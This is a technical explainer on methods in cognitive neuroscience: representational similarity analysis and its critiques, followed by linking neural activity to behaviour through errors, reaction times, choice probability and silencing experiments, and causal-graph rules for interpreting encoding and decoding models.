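For a single voxel with a true difference of δ, the two estimates are δ + e₁ and δ + e₂. On average, squaring one estimate gives δ² plus the noise variance. Multiplying the two estimates gives an average of δ², because independent errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. If the region does not distinguish two stimuli, this product can be negative, and it averages zero over many measurements.

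Noise can change the expected order of the distances because it does not add the same amount to each. A stimulus with fewer repetitions has a noisier pattern and appears further from all the others, while two stimuli shown close together share slow fluctuations in the signal and appear too similar. Using separate runs removes both distortions.

### Comparing two matrices

Differences in firing rates need not be proportional to differences in blood oxygen, so researchers often use a rank correlation, which measures only whether pairs of stimuli that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other. They test the correlation by shuffling, as they do for decoding accuracy, because the distances are not independent: one unusual stimulus affects n − 1 of them. The shuffle reorders the stimuli in one RDM, moving its rows and columns together.

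Even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with noisy data, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could be expected to reach. Suppose ten people's RDMs each consist of a shared RDM plus individual noise with the same variance as the shared RDM. A model that matched the shared RDM exactly would correlate at 0.71 with each person's RDM. The researcher does not know the shared RDM, but can correlate each person's RDM with the average of the other nine, which gives 0.67, and with the average of all ten, which gives 0.74. The first figure is too low because the average of nine is still noisy, and the second is too high because the average of ten includes the person's own noise, so the true ceiling lies between the two.

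### The same pictures in people and monkeys

The best-known application is *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008). The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. The study used 92 photographs of isolated objects, including human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artefacts. Four people viewed them in an fMRI scanner, and the monkey data came from 674 single cells in two animals.

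The 4,186 pairwise correlation distances in human IT correlated at 0.49 with those in monkey IT. In both species the patterns formed two main clusters, animate and inanimate, with separate clusters for faces and bodies within the animate one. Distances between objects of the same category also agreed across species, so the match was not due to categories alone. Early visual cortex did not show this categorical structure.

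The species and the instruments both differed, so it is hard to judge how much noise lowers the figure of 0.49. The monkey patterns were also composites. In *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, Tanaka (2017) reports that his team recorded one or two cells at a time over several months, using 1,084 images, and combined the responses afterwards. A composite preserves each cell's preferences but not the noise that cells share at any one moment, and this shared noise affects what information a downstream neuron could extract.

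Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects as similar if they evoke similar patterns in human IT. IT explained the judgements better than early visual cortex, other regions of the same pathway or a range of computational models did. This makes IT a better candidate for what people use to judge similarity, but the evidence is still correlational.

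### Identical matrices, different readouts

An RDM leaves out which neuron does what. Suppose region A contains two neurons, which respond to a cat with (2, 0), a dog with (2, 1), a car with (0, 0) and a bus with (0, 1). In region B the two neurons swap roles, so the responses are (0, 2), (1, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared Euclidean distances are the same in both regions:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
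|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Car | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bus | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The RDMs correlate perfectly. But suppose a later cell receives input only from a region's first neuron. In region A, that input is 2 for the cat and the dog and 0 for the car and the bus, so it distinguishes animals from vehicles. In region B, it is 0 for the cat and the car and 1 for the dog and the bus, so it distinguishes the smaller member of each pair from the larger one, but not animals from vehicles.

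A cell that received both inputs and could adjust its weights would extract the same distinctions from either region. It could separate animals from vehicles, or large from small, but no weighted sum of the inputs could separate the cat and the bus from the dog and the car. The RDM therefore describes what a linear readout with suitable connections could obtain, but not what the existing connections pass on.

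Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, turn this intuition into a theorem about several close relatives of RSA. They put the responses of one system in a matrix X, with a row for each of M stimuli and a column for each neuron, and those of another system in Y. Each column has mean zero. A decoding task is a list z that assigns a target value to each stimulus, for instance +1 to animals and −1 to vehicles. For each task they find the weights w that maximise

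(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

The first term rewards outputs that agree with the target, and the second imposes a cost that depends on the choice of G. They do the same for Y, then multiply the two systems' outputs stimulus by stimulus and add up the products. Averaged over random tasks, in which the target values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this agreement equals

Tr(K_X K_Y), where K_X = (1/M) X G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀ

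K_X is a table of similarities between stimuli. If G penalises only large weights, the agreement, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, equals centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure for comparing artificial networks. CKA uses similarities and RSA uses distances, but the distances can be computed from the similarities. The squared Euclidean distance between stimuli i and j is kᵢᵢ + kⱼⱼ − 2kᵢⱼ, where kᵢⱼ is an entry of XXᵀ. If G instead penalises the activity of the readout, the agreement becomes a measure based on canonical correlations, which gives weak and strong signals more equal influence.

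Comparing geometries therefore measures how well two systems agree in decoding, but only on average over tasks. Most random labellings of 92 pictures are useless to any animal, and two systems can agree well on average while disagreeing on the one distinction that matters for behaviour. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst cases, and suggest comparing systems on a fixed task when there is a hypothesis to test. The theorem does not settle the dispute, described in the previous section, over whether linear readout is a good stand-in for what the brain does.

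### Matching by accident of the stimuli

Two systems can also produce similar RDMs because of the experimenter's choice of stimuli. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed two systems that transform their inputs differently. In one, the similarity of two objects decreases with the distance between them in a two-dimensional feature space, while in the other it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

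Suppose birds lie around the point (1, 4), bicycles around (4, 1), dogs around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (4, 4). Birds and bicycles are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so both systems separate them. Dogs and aeroplanes are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates them. In simulations, Dujmović and colleagues found that the two systems' similarity matrices correlated strongly for birds and bicycles but only weakly for dogs and aeroplanes. They call the misleading match a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the stimulus set a "modulation effect".

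Dujmović and colleagues criticise, among others, an inference by Cichy and colleagues, who found that representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) from networks trained to categorise objects corresponded to RDMs from human MEG and fMRI data, and concluded that the brain's visual hierarchy emerges from the demands of categorising objects. But a network that relied on texture and a brain that relied on shape could produce similar RDMs if objects with similar shapes in the stimulus set also had similar textures. Dujmović and colleagues argue that such confounds are likely in standard image sets, because the image categories form a hierarchy, and that cross-validation does not remove them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, note that deep networks score well on RSA yet fail to account for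 the results of most vision experiments in psychology, a conflict that such confounds could explain.

### Changing the geometry but not the function

The converse error is to infer from different RDMs that two systems do different things. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to analyse completely. An input x passes through one set of weights to a hidden layer, h = W₁x, and through a second set to the output, y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel. But the hidden activity becomes Qh, and its geometry can change greatly.

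Take region A as the hidden layer, multiply the second neuron's response by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4. Later cells receive exactly the same total input as before. But the squared distance between the cat and the dog rises from 1 to 16, while that between the cat and the car stays at 4. The correlation between the old and new RDMs is −0.04. (The Mahalanobis distance would not change if all the noise arrived with the input, because the stretch would magnify signal and noise alike. It would change if some noise arose in the neuron itself.)

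Braun and colleagues trained networks to place items in a hierarchy and found a solution that performs the task perfectly even though its hidden patterns for the items trace the outline of an elephant. When they let a network drift at random among equally good, unconstrained solutions like this one, its RSA similarity to another network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

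RSA becomes more reliable if something restricts which networks can compute a given function. Among networks with the smallest possible weights, those that compute the same function differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden activity, which leave the RDM unchanged. Robustness to noise in the weights has a similar effect. An error in an outgoing weight affects the output in proportion to the hidden activity, and an error in an incoming weight affects it in proportion to the outgoing weights, so a robust network has to keep both the hidden activity and the outgoing weights small. Robustness to noise in the input, or good performance on new data, does not impose this restriction. Synapses fluctuate, so the brain may be under pressure to tolerate noise in its weights, but Braun and colleagues caution against assuming that similar function and similar geometry go together without a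 specific justification.

The proofs cover linear networks. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, the researchers reshaped the hidden patterns for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's answer to any training image. They had to search for that solution deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

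### Features that dominate the matrix

Ordinary training produces a milder mismatch. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Each network had a separate output for each feature and learned both perfectly. Yet in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained over half the variance in activity and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

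The network used the weak signal. The researchers computed the average difference in activity between inputs with and without the hard feature, then added it to the network's activity or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answers about the hard feature, and it affected answers about the easy one only when the change was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing answers about the easy one.

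RDMs built from ordinary distances mainly reflect the features with the most variance. In region A, the first neuron separates animals from vehicles by 2 units and the second separates large from small by 1. The RDM of a region with only the first neuron would correlate with region A's at 0.97, even though that region doesn't separate large from small. With only the second neuron, the correlation would be −0.28. Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in trained networks, where two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. The results were similar when they replaced Euclidean distance with one based on the angle between patterns.

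The gap arose partly because the networks learned the easy feature first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, so networks that give the same answers may have different hidden patterns. In images of single objects, however, one type of vision network represented shape most strongly even though colour was easier to learn, so the bias does not always favour the easy feature.

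These results make the noise ceiling harder to interpret. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point out that the part of one person's brain activity that can't be predicted from another's may not be noise, since the two brains might compute the same thing in incompatible formats. In their simulations, networks trained only on easy features matched networks trained on hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched one another. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without performing the computation of interest. Nobody yet knows whether brains have the same bias, which is easy to measure in a network because the experimenter decides which features it must compute.

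### How proponents respond

Defenders of RSA accept that one high correlation proves little. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a single model's success hardly constrains theory, and that progress comes from testing many models against the same data and comparing them statistically. If a texture-based model and a shape-based model both correlate with IT, the researcher should look for stimuli on which their predictions differ. Dujmovic and colleagues, who are critics of RSA, similarly recommend manipulating images in theoretically motivated ways, for example by putting one object's texture on another object's shape.

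Proponents have also changed how they calculate uncertainty. Older analyses often treated the stimuli as fixed, so their conclusions applied only to those stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) sets out methods for drawing conclusions that generalise to new people and new stimuli at once. One method, the bootstrap, repeatedly samples from the people and stimuli in the study, allowing repeats, and checks whether one model still outperforms another. For models with adjustable parameters, two-way cross-validation sets aside both people and stimuli for testing. The methods gave valid results in simulations with deep networks and in resampled brain recordings, where the correct answer was known.

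This protects against a result that depends on a few unusual pictures, but only within the population the pictures came from. A researcher who resamples pictures of birds and bicycles learns what to expect from other pictures of birds and bicycles. Dujmović and colleagues' two systems would still match under this resampling, and the difference between them would appear only if the researcher added dogs and aeroplanes.

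Weak but important features are harder to deal with. A measure could give every dimension of the activity equal weight, but Lampinen and colleagues object that most dimensions may be noise. In their two-feature network, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affected the answers. If region B always has region A's responses with the neurons swapped, the two regions' RDMs will be identical for every set of pictures. Only examining the connections to later cells, or changing one neuron's activity in an experiment, could then show that the regions contribute differently to behaviour.

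## Relating neural activity to behaviour trial by trial

People and animals often respond differently to the same stimulus on different trials. If their judgements depend on a pattern of neural activity, changes in the pattern from trial to trial should correlate with changes in behaviour. Researchers therefore test whether decodable information varies with errors, reaction times or choices.

The simplest test is whether a classifier and a person are less accurate on the same stimuli. Ritchie and colleagues cite an early EEG study in which Philiastides and Sajda found no significant difference between the two accuracy curves. But degrading a picture makes a person's judgement harder and also weakens the signal throughout the visual system, so the curves could agree even for an area the judgement doesn't depend on. It is more informative to compare trials on which the stimuli are alike but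 the behaviour differs.

### Correct and incorrect trials

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, compared correct and incorrect trials while people judged the shapes of objects. Response patterns contained information about shape category in both the retinotopic cortex (the early areas that map the visual field) and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later region that responds to objects. In LOC, a classifier could extract this information on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. In the retinotopic cortex, the pattern was no stronger on correct trials. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some of these patterns when it performs the task.

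The judgement could still depend on the retinotopic areas, because most of the visual input to LOC passes through them. If mistakes arise at a later stage, the pattern in these early areas will be equally good on correct and incorrect trials even though the judgement depends on it. In LOC, a weak pattern may have caused the mistake, or a lapse of attention may have both weakened the pattern and led the person to answer wrongly.

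The link with behaviour also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Haushofer, Livingstone and Kanwisher (2008) report in *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* that the link Williams and colleagues found with correct answers held in the rear part of LOC but not in the front. Haushofer and colleagues' own experiment used subtler differences in shape and measured how similar the shapes looked to people. Perceived similarity matched the activity patterns in the front part but not in the rear.

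Errors can also show whether activity follows the stimulus or the choice. The two match on correct trials, so a decoder that predicts one also predicts the other, but they differ on errors. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025) describes errors monkeys made when choosing an answer after seeing a cue. On these trials, activity throughout the visual cortex and IT still revealed which cue the monkey had seen. The wrong choice was easiest to decode from the prefrontal cortex, even though the analysis used only activity from before the response. Woolgar and colleagues found something similar in people, according to *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (2021), a summary from their research unit, the MRC CBU in Cambridge. Only patterns in frontal and parietal regions predicted what sort of error a person would make.

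Activity can also change during a trial from the pattern for the stimulus direction to the pattern for the opposite direction. In *Short-term memory errors are strongly associated with a drift in neural activity* (2025), researchers trained a classifier on posterior parietal activity from correct trials, then applied it to error trials. At first it identified the stimulus direction almost as well as on correct trials. During the delay before the response, its accuracy fell rapidly and ended below chance, so the activity had come to resemble the pattern for the opposite direction.

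Activity that matches the wrong answer is more closely related to the decision than activity that matches the stimulus, but it may result from the decision. An area that received a copy of the chosen answer, or prepared the movement to report it, would show the same activity.

### Reaction times and the classifier's boundary

Reaction times are a finer measure than errors. If the brain divides activity patterns in roughly the same place as a linear classifier does, people should respond faster to objects whose patterns lie further from the classifier's boundary.

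*Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* (Ritchie and Carlson, 2016) describes a 2014 test of this by Carlson and colleagues, using fMRI data for the 92 photographs with which Kriegeskorte and colleagues had compared humans and monkeys. The researchers trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate objects using activity in human IT, and measured each object's distance from the boundary. A separate group of people then categorised the same objects as quickly as they could. They were faster for objects further from the boundary, but this relationship was driven mainly by the animate objects. *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson, 2015) reports a follow-up with MEG, in which the people being scanned also did the categorising. The researchers repeated the distance calculation every 20 milliseconds.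 Distance predicted reaction time when the categories were easiest to decode, and also later.

In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) mapped where in the brain this relation holds. They moved a searchlight, a small sphere of neighbouring voxels, through the brain and trained a new classifier at each position. They then calculated how accurately each classifier decoded the category and how well distance from its boundary predicted reaction time. They analysed two fMRI experiments with 15 people each, one with 92 objects and one with 118, and collected reaction times online from 50 other people for each pair of categories.

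In the first experiment, 11,745 voxels distinguished animate from inanimate objects, and distance predicted reaction times to animate objects in 6,410. The corresponding figures in the second were 8,824 and 2,015. Distance predicted reaction times in a growing proportion of each region along the ventral visual pathway towards IT. Animacy was also decodable from parts of the prefrontal cortex, but distance did not predict reaction times there. Humans were distinguishable from animals in 4,863 voxels, but distance did not predict reaction times in any of them.

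Distance also did not predict reaction times to inanimate objects in any voxel of either experiment. This may be because people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none. Grootswagers and colleagues tested this idea with faces and bodies, neither of which is defined by the absence of something. Distance still predicted reaction times for faces, in 226 voxels, but not for bodies. People may have treated this task as a search for faces, but the asymmetry is a problem for the claim that the brain uses the classifier's boundary, because distance should then predict reaction times on both sides of it.

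These fMRI studies compare objects rather than trials, and take the brain activity and the reaction times from different people. Any property that makes an object easy to recognise could therefore produce the correlation. A large or colourful animal might evoke a distinctive pattern in an area that plays no part in the decision, and people might categorise it quickly. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, removed one confound by choosing objects whose shape was unrelated to whether they were animate, and distance still correlated with reaction time. But researchers cannot control for every property of an object, and Grootswagers and colleagues say that their method shows only that information is in a format suitable for the decision. A null result is also inconclusive, since the brain may combine activity over a wider area than the searchlight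 covers.

### Choice probability

Researchers who record from animals can repeat the same stimulus many times, which removes differences between objects. Suppose a monkey reports whether dots are moving left or right while researchers record an MT neuron that responds more strongly to rightward motion. They take the trials with one stimulus and sort them by the monkey's answer. *Choice probability* is the probability that a spike count drawn at random from the "right" trials is larger than one drawn at random from the "left" trials. If the neuron fired 9, 12 and 15 spikes before "right" answers and 8, 10 and 11 before "left" answers, the "right" count is larger in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.78. A value of 0.5 means that the spike count does not predict the choice.

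Britten and colleagues (1996) measured choice probability for 299 MT neurons in four monkeys. The average was about 0.55, and neural activity was related to choices even when the dots had no net direction of motion, so that nothing on the screen favoured either answer. Neurons more sensitive to weak motion tended to predict choices better. De-Wit and colleagues credit researchers in this area with calling such activity a "correlate" of the decision and not a representation of it.

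There are three main accounts of why a sensory neuron's firing predicts an animal's choices. In the feedforward account, random variation in the neuron's firing influences the decision. In the feedback account, areas involved in the decision send signals back to sensory areas as the animal starts to favour an answer. In the third, the neuron shares noise with neurons that influence the decision, but neither influences the decision itself nor responds to it. Other factors that affect both firing and choice can have the same effect as shared noise. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) give reward and movement planning as examples in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*.

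The accounts are compatible because one neuron's choice probability may have several sources. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (2014) points out that if feedback is the main source, the pattern of choice probabilities across neurons need not reflect how the brain reads those neurons. According to *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* (2020), several experiments support a role for feedback.

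### How a neuron the brain ignores can predict choices

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues give the algebra behind the shared-noise account. Suppose the brain estimates the stimulus with a linear readout of N neurons:

ŝ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

The *choice correlation* Cₖ is the correlation between neuron k's response and this estimate when the stimulus is fixed. It equals

Cₖ = (w₁Σₖ₁ + w₂Σₖ₂ + … + w_N Σₖ_N) / (σₖ σ_ŝ)

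where Σₖⱼ is the noise covariance of neurons k and j, σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron k's noise and σ_ŝ that of the estimate. If the brain ignores neuron k, its weight wₖ is zero and its own term disappears from the sum. The terms for the neurons it shares noise with remain. In the two-unit example, the choice correlation of the ignored unit is 0.8, the same as the correlation between the units' noise.

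Choice correlation converts directly into choice probability. If the noise is Gaussian and the stimulus favours neither answer, the choice probability is

½ + (2/π) arcsin(Cₖ/√2)

Small correlations between many neurons can make an ignored neuron almost indistinguishable from one that the brain reads. Suppose the brain averages 100 equally noisy neurons, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.1. The brain ignores another neuron, whose noise has the same correlation with each of the 100. Each neuron in the average would have a choice probability of 0.65, and the ignored neuron 0.64. With 200 trials, the standard error of each measured value would be about 0.04, far too large to tell them apart. If the noise were independent, the values would be 0.55 and 0.50.

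An experimenter could in principle measure all the covariances and solve for the weights, but this is hard because the neurons may be spread over several areas and the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of neurons.

Choice correlations can still test whether the readout is as good as possible. With the best possible weights, the formula reduces to

Cₖ = ϑ / ϑₖ

where ϑ is the smallest difference between stimuli that the animal can reliably detect and ϑₖ is the smallest difference that an observer could detect from neuron k alone. If a monkey can distinguish headings 2 degrees apart and the neuron alone would require 10 degrees, the choice correlation should be 0.2, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.59. The neuron's weight does not appear in the formula, so choice correlations that fit it suggest that the readout as a whole is efficient without showing how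 much any one neuron contributes.

Britten and colleagues' finding that more sensitive neurons have higher choice probabilities cannot settle the dispute, because either account can explain it. In the feedforward account, the relation follows if the readout weights neurons optimally. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* (2022) derives the same relation from feedback. If the animal's changing beliefs about the stimulus feed back to sensory neurons, they alter each neuron's response in proportion to its sensitivity.

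### Inferring how much weight an area has

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues showed that researchers can learn something about the readout without measuring every covariance, if they also know how silencing an area affects performance. They treat the animal's estimate as a weighted sum of one estimate from each area:

ŝ = a₁ŝ₁ + a₂ŝ₂, with a₁ + a₂ = 1

Together, choice correlations and the effects of silencing constrain the values of a₁ and a₂. This method has been applied to a puzzle about two areas that carry signals about a monkey's heading. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predict the monkey's judgements better, but only silencing the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) impairs them. The data are consistent with the brain giving VIP either too much weight or too little, depending on the structure of the noise.

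Silencing an area that has too much weight can leave performance unchanged, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the estimate from MSTd has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the estimate from VIP one of 2 degrees, with independent noise. The best weights are 0.8 for MSTd and 0.2 for VIP. If the brain instead uses 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation of the combined estimate is √(0.6² × 1² + 0.4² × 2²) = 1 degree. If VIP is silenced and the brain relies on MSTd alone, the standard deviation is still 1 degree, because the animal loses VIP's noise along with its information. Silencing MSTd instead doubles it to 2 degrees. Yet with both areas active, the final judgement correlates at 0.8 with the estimate from VIP and at only 0.6 with the estimate from MSTd. The example reproduces both halves of the puzzle, even though VIP has 40 per cent of the weight in the judgement.

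A single VIP neuron could predict choices better than any single MSTd neuron even if the brain ignored VIP entirely and averaged many MSTd neurons. Most of the noise in each MSTd neuron may be private to that neuron and cancel in the average, so the neuron would predict choices poorly. A VIP neuron would predict them better if it had less private noise and shared the noise that remains after averaging.

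Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose distinguishing the explanations by measuring choice correlations while one area is silenced. In the numerical example, silencing VIP would raise the correlation between the MSTd estimate and the judgement from 0.6 to 1. If the brain had ignored VIP all along, silencing it would leave that correlation unchanged. The test could mislead if the brain adjusted its weights in some other way after losing an area.

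### Information about the stimulus that informs the choice

A neuron can carry information about the stimulus and also predict the choice, even if the choice doesn't depend on the stimulus information it carries. Its spike count might depend on the direction of the dots, while the timing of its spikes varies with the monkey's bias towards one side. A researcher who measured the two kinds of information separately would find both and might wrongly conclude that the monkey uses the spike count to choose.

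Panzeri and colleagues proposed measuring *intersection information*, the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that also informs the choice. It cannot exceed either the activity's information about the stimulus or its information about the choice, and it can be zero even when both are large.

One test for it is whether the animal chooses correctly more often when the activity indicates the correct stimulus. Suppose a decoder identifies the stimulus from spike counts on 80 per cent of trials, and the animal answers correctly on 75 per cent. If the animal is right 75 per cent of the time whether the decoder is right or wrong, the decoder's errors are unrelated to the animal's. If the animal is right on 84 per cent of the trials that the decoder gets right and on only 39 per cent of the others, the spike counts carry stimulus information that is correlated with the choice. The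 comparison of correct and incorrect trials by Williams and colleagues is a coarse version of this test.

The researcher has to make the comparison separately for each stimulus, because an easy stimulus could help both the decoder and the animal. Even then, shared noise can produce a positive result, as it would for the ignored unit in the two-unit example. The measure is most useful for ruling out features of the activity and for choosing which of the remaining ones to manipulate.

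### Choice signals in silenced cortex

Hou and colleagues tried to separate the sources of choice probability by measuring it in local field potentials before and after they stopped the local neurons from firing. These potentials largely reflect synaptic currents, so they persist when the neurons that receive the input stop firing. The team reanalysed recordings from MT in two macaques that reported the direction of moving dots, and from V4, a visual area involved in recognising form, in two others that judged whether a noisy pattern was circular or radial.

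In each of 14 sessions, the monkey did the task before and after an injection of muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The drug usually spreads less than 2 mm, and it stopped all detectable spiking at the electrodes. The monkeys then needed stronger stimuli to perform as well as before, so both areas contribute to their tasks. Saline injections had no such effect. Because choice probability can vary with difficulty, Hou and colleagues compared harder stimuli from before the injection with easier ones from after it, so that accuracy was about the same.

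They divided the field potential into frequency bands and calculated choice probability for the power in each. Between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, high-gamma power (70 to 150 Hz) had a choice probability of 0.521 before muscimol and 0.501 after it, which is not significantly different from chance. Low-gamma power (30 to 70 Hz) had a choice probability of 0.526 before and 0.521 after. The two areas gave similar results:

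| Measure | Area | Before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-gamma choice probability | MT | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| High-gamma choice probability | V4 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| Low-gamma choice probability | MT | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Low-gamma choice probability | V4 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| Accuracy of decoding the stimulus from high-gamma power | MT | 0.566 | 0.519 |
| Accuracy of decoding the stimulus from high-gamma power | V4 | 0.626 | 0.616 |

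The low-gamma result is easier to interpret. After the injection, the silenced neurons could not send spikes to other areas, so the remaining signal could not have influenced the choice through them. Hou and colleagues suggest that this signal reflects either feedback from areas involved in the decision or noise shared with other sensory areas, which may themselves influence the choice.

They interpret the loss of the high-gamma signal as consistent with a feedforward influence on the decision. But high-gamma power closely follows the firing of nearby neurons, so silencing them with muscimol would remove the choice signal even if feedback had produced it by making them fire more before one of the answers. The monkeys' poorer performance shows that the silenced tissue matters for the task, but not that these fluctuations do. In the parietal cortex, too, neurons often predict choices strongly,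 but some experiments found that silencing them had little effect.

The choice probabilities that Hou and colleagues report are also hard to compare in size with those that Britten and colleagues obtained from spikes, because Hou and colleagues adjusted the power values in an unusual way. They subtracted the median and divided by the spread separately for each choice. As they describe it, this step removes any overall difference in power between the two choices, which is the main thing choice probability normally measures, and leaves only differences in the shape of the distributions.

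A slower band, from 5 to 30 Hz, contained a signal related to reward. In three of the four monkeys, power in this band during the 300 milliseconds before the stimulus had a higher choice probability if the previous trial was unrewarded. In one of these monkeys, choice probability was 0.533 after an unrewarded trial and 0.513 after a rewarded one. This signal preceded the stimulus, so it cannot be a response to it. After muscimol, all four monkeys showed this difference.

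Researchers often use timing to separate feedforward signals from feedback, on the assumption that feedback arrives later. Timing did not help here because the differences between frequency bands were not statistically reliable. Before muscimol was given, choice signals emerged after about 101 milliseconds in the high-gamma band, 110 in the low-gamma band and 116 in the slowest band.

Hou and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could identify the stimulus from signals in tissue whose neurons had stopped firing. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. After the injection, accuracy barely changed in V4, from 62.6 to 61.6 per cent, but fell close to chance in MT, from 56.6 to 51.9 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only six sessions in V4 and eight in MT, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. The analysis used only clear stimuli and a new classifier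 trained after the injection, so it shows how well the stimulus could still be decoded, but not whether the signal kept its original form. The V4 signal probably came from synaptic input that continued to arrive from other areas, perhaps with some contribution from active tissue nearby. It could be decoded about as well as before, even though the neurons at that site could no longer pass it on.

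## Inferring causes from recordings alone

Hou and colleagues could rule out one causal route from low-gamma activity to the monkeys' choices because they had stopped the local neurons from firing. Most experiments only record brain activity, but recordings alone can still rule out some causal explanations. Researchers can work out which ones using the theory of causal graphs, which was developed mainly in statistics and computer science.

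### Chains, common causes and common effects

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. X is a cause of Y if setting X to different values by intervention would change the probabilities of Y.

In a *chain*, one variable affects another through a third. For example, light affects the retina, which affects V1. Light and V1 activity are correlated, but someone who knew exactly what the retina was sending would learn nothing more about V1 activity from the light.

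A *common cause* is a variable that affects two others, as when the motor cortex moves the arm and sends a copy of the command to the somatosensory cortex. Somatosensory activity and the movement are then correlated across all trials, but not among trials with the same motor command.

In a *common effect*, two variables affect a third. For example, a face on the screen and high arousal might both make a visual neuron fire more. If the experimenter chooses the pictures at random, faces and arousal are unrelated. But they are related among the trials on which the neuron fired strongly, because if one of those trials had no face, the animal was probably aroused.

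A chain and a common cause produce the same pattern of statistical dependence, while a common effect produces a different one. Recordings therefore cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause without further information, such as which event came first. Inferring any of these structures from data requires assuming faithfulness, which means that no two influences cancel exactly. If one area excited another directly and inhibited it equally through a third, the first two would look unrelated.

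Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, apply this to a claim from a review of emotional memory that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should correlate with memory overall, but not among trials with the same hippocampal activity. Both predictions would also hold if the hippocampus affected memory and the amygdala separately, so confirming them would show only that the amygdala does not affect memory directly.

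### Rules for encoding and decoding models

Weichwald and colleagues turned this reasoning into rules for two common analyses. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, while a decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity. A feature, such as the power at one electrode, is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition, and in a decoding model if adding it to all the other recorded features improves the prediction.

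The conclusions also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus that the experimenter randomises or a response that the experimenter merely observes.

| Encoding model | Decoding model | Randomised stimulus | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Not used | The stimulus affects the feature | The feature affects the response, or they share a cause |
| Irrelevant | Not used | The stimulus does not affect the feature | The feature does not affect the response |
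| Not used | Relevant or irrelevant | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Relevant | Relevant | The stimulus affects the feature, perhaps indirectly | The feature affects the response, or they share a cause |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | The stimulus affects the feature only through other recorded features | The feature does not affect the response directly |
| Irrelevant | Relevant | The feature is not an effect but helps to interpret others | The feature is not a cause but helps to interpret others |
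| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The feature is neither an effect nor helpful context | The feature is neither a cause nor helpful context |

Decoding is inconclusive by itself for two reasons. A decoder may leave out a feature that the stimulus affects because another feature already supplies the same information, as retinal activity would for V1. It may also use a feature that the stimulus does not affect. In the example of the face and the aroused animal, a measure of arousal would help a decoder estimate how much of the neuron's firing was due to a face.

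The rules give the right answer for the earlier two-unit example, in which the choice depends only on r₂. Unit r₁ varies with the choice but adds nothing to the prediction once r₂ is known, so it is not a direct cause. But if the researcher had not recorded r₂, or had recorded it with noise, r₁ would improve the prediction and the result would be inconclusive. The rules also assume that the researcher can detect every dependence, while in practice "irrelevant" often means only that the experiment found no significant effect.

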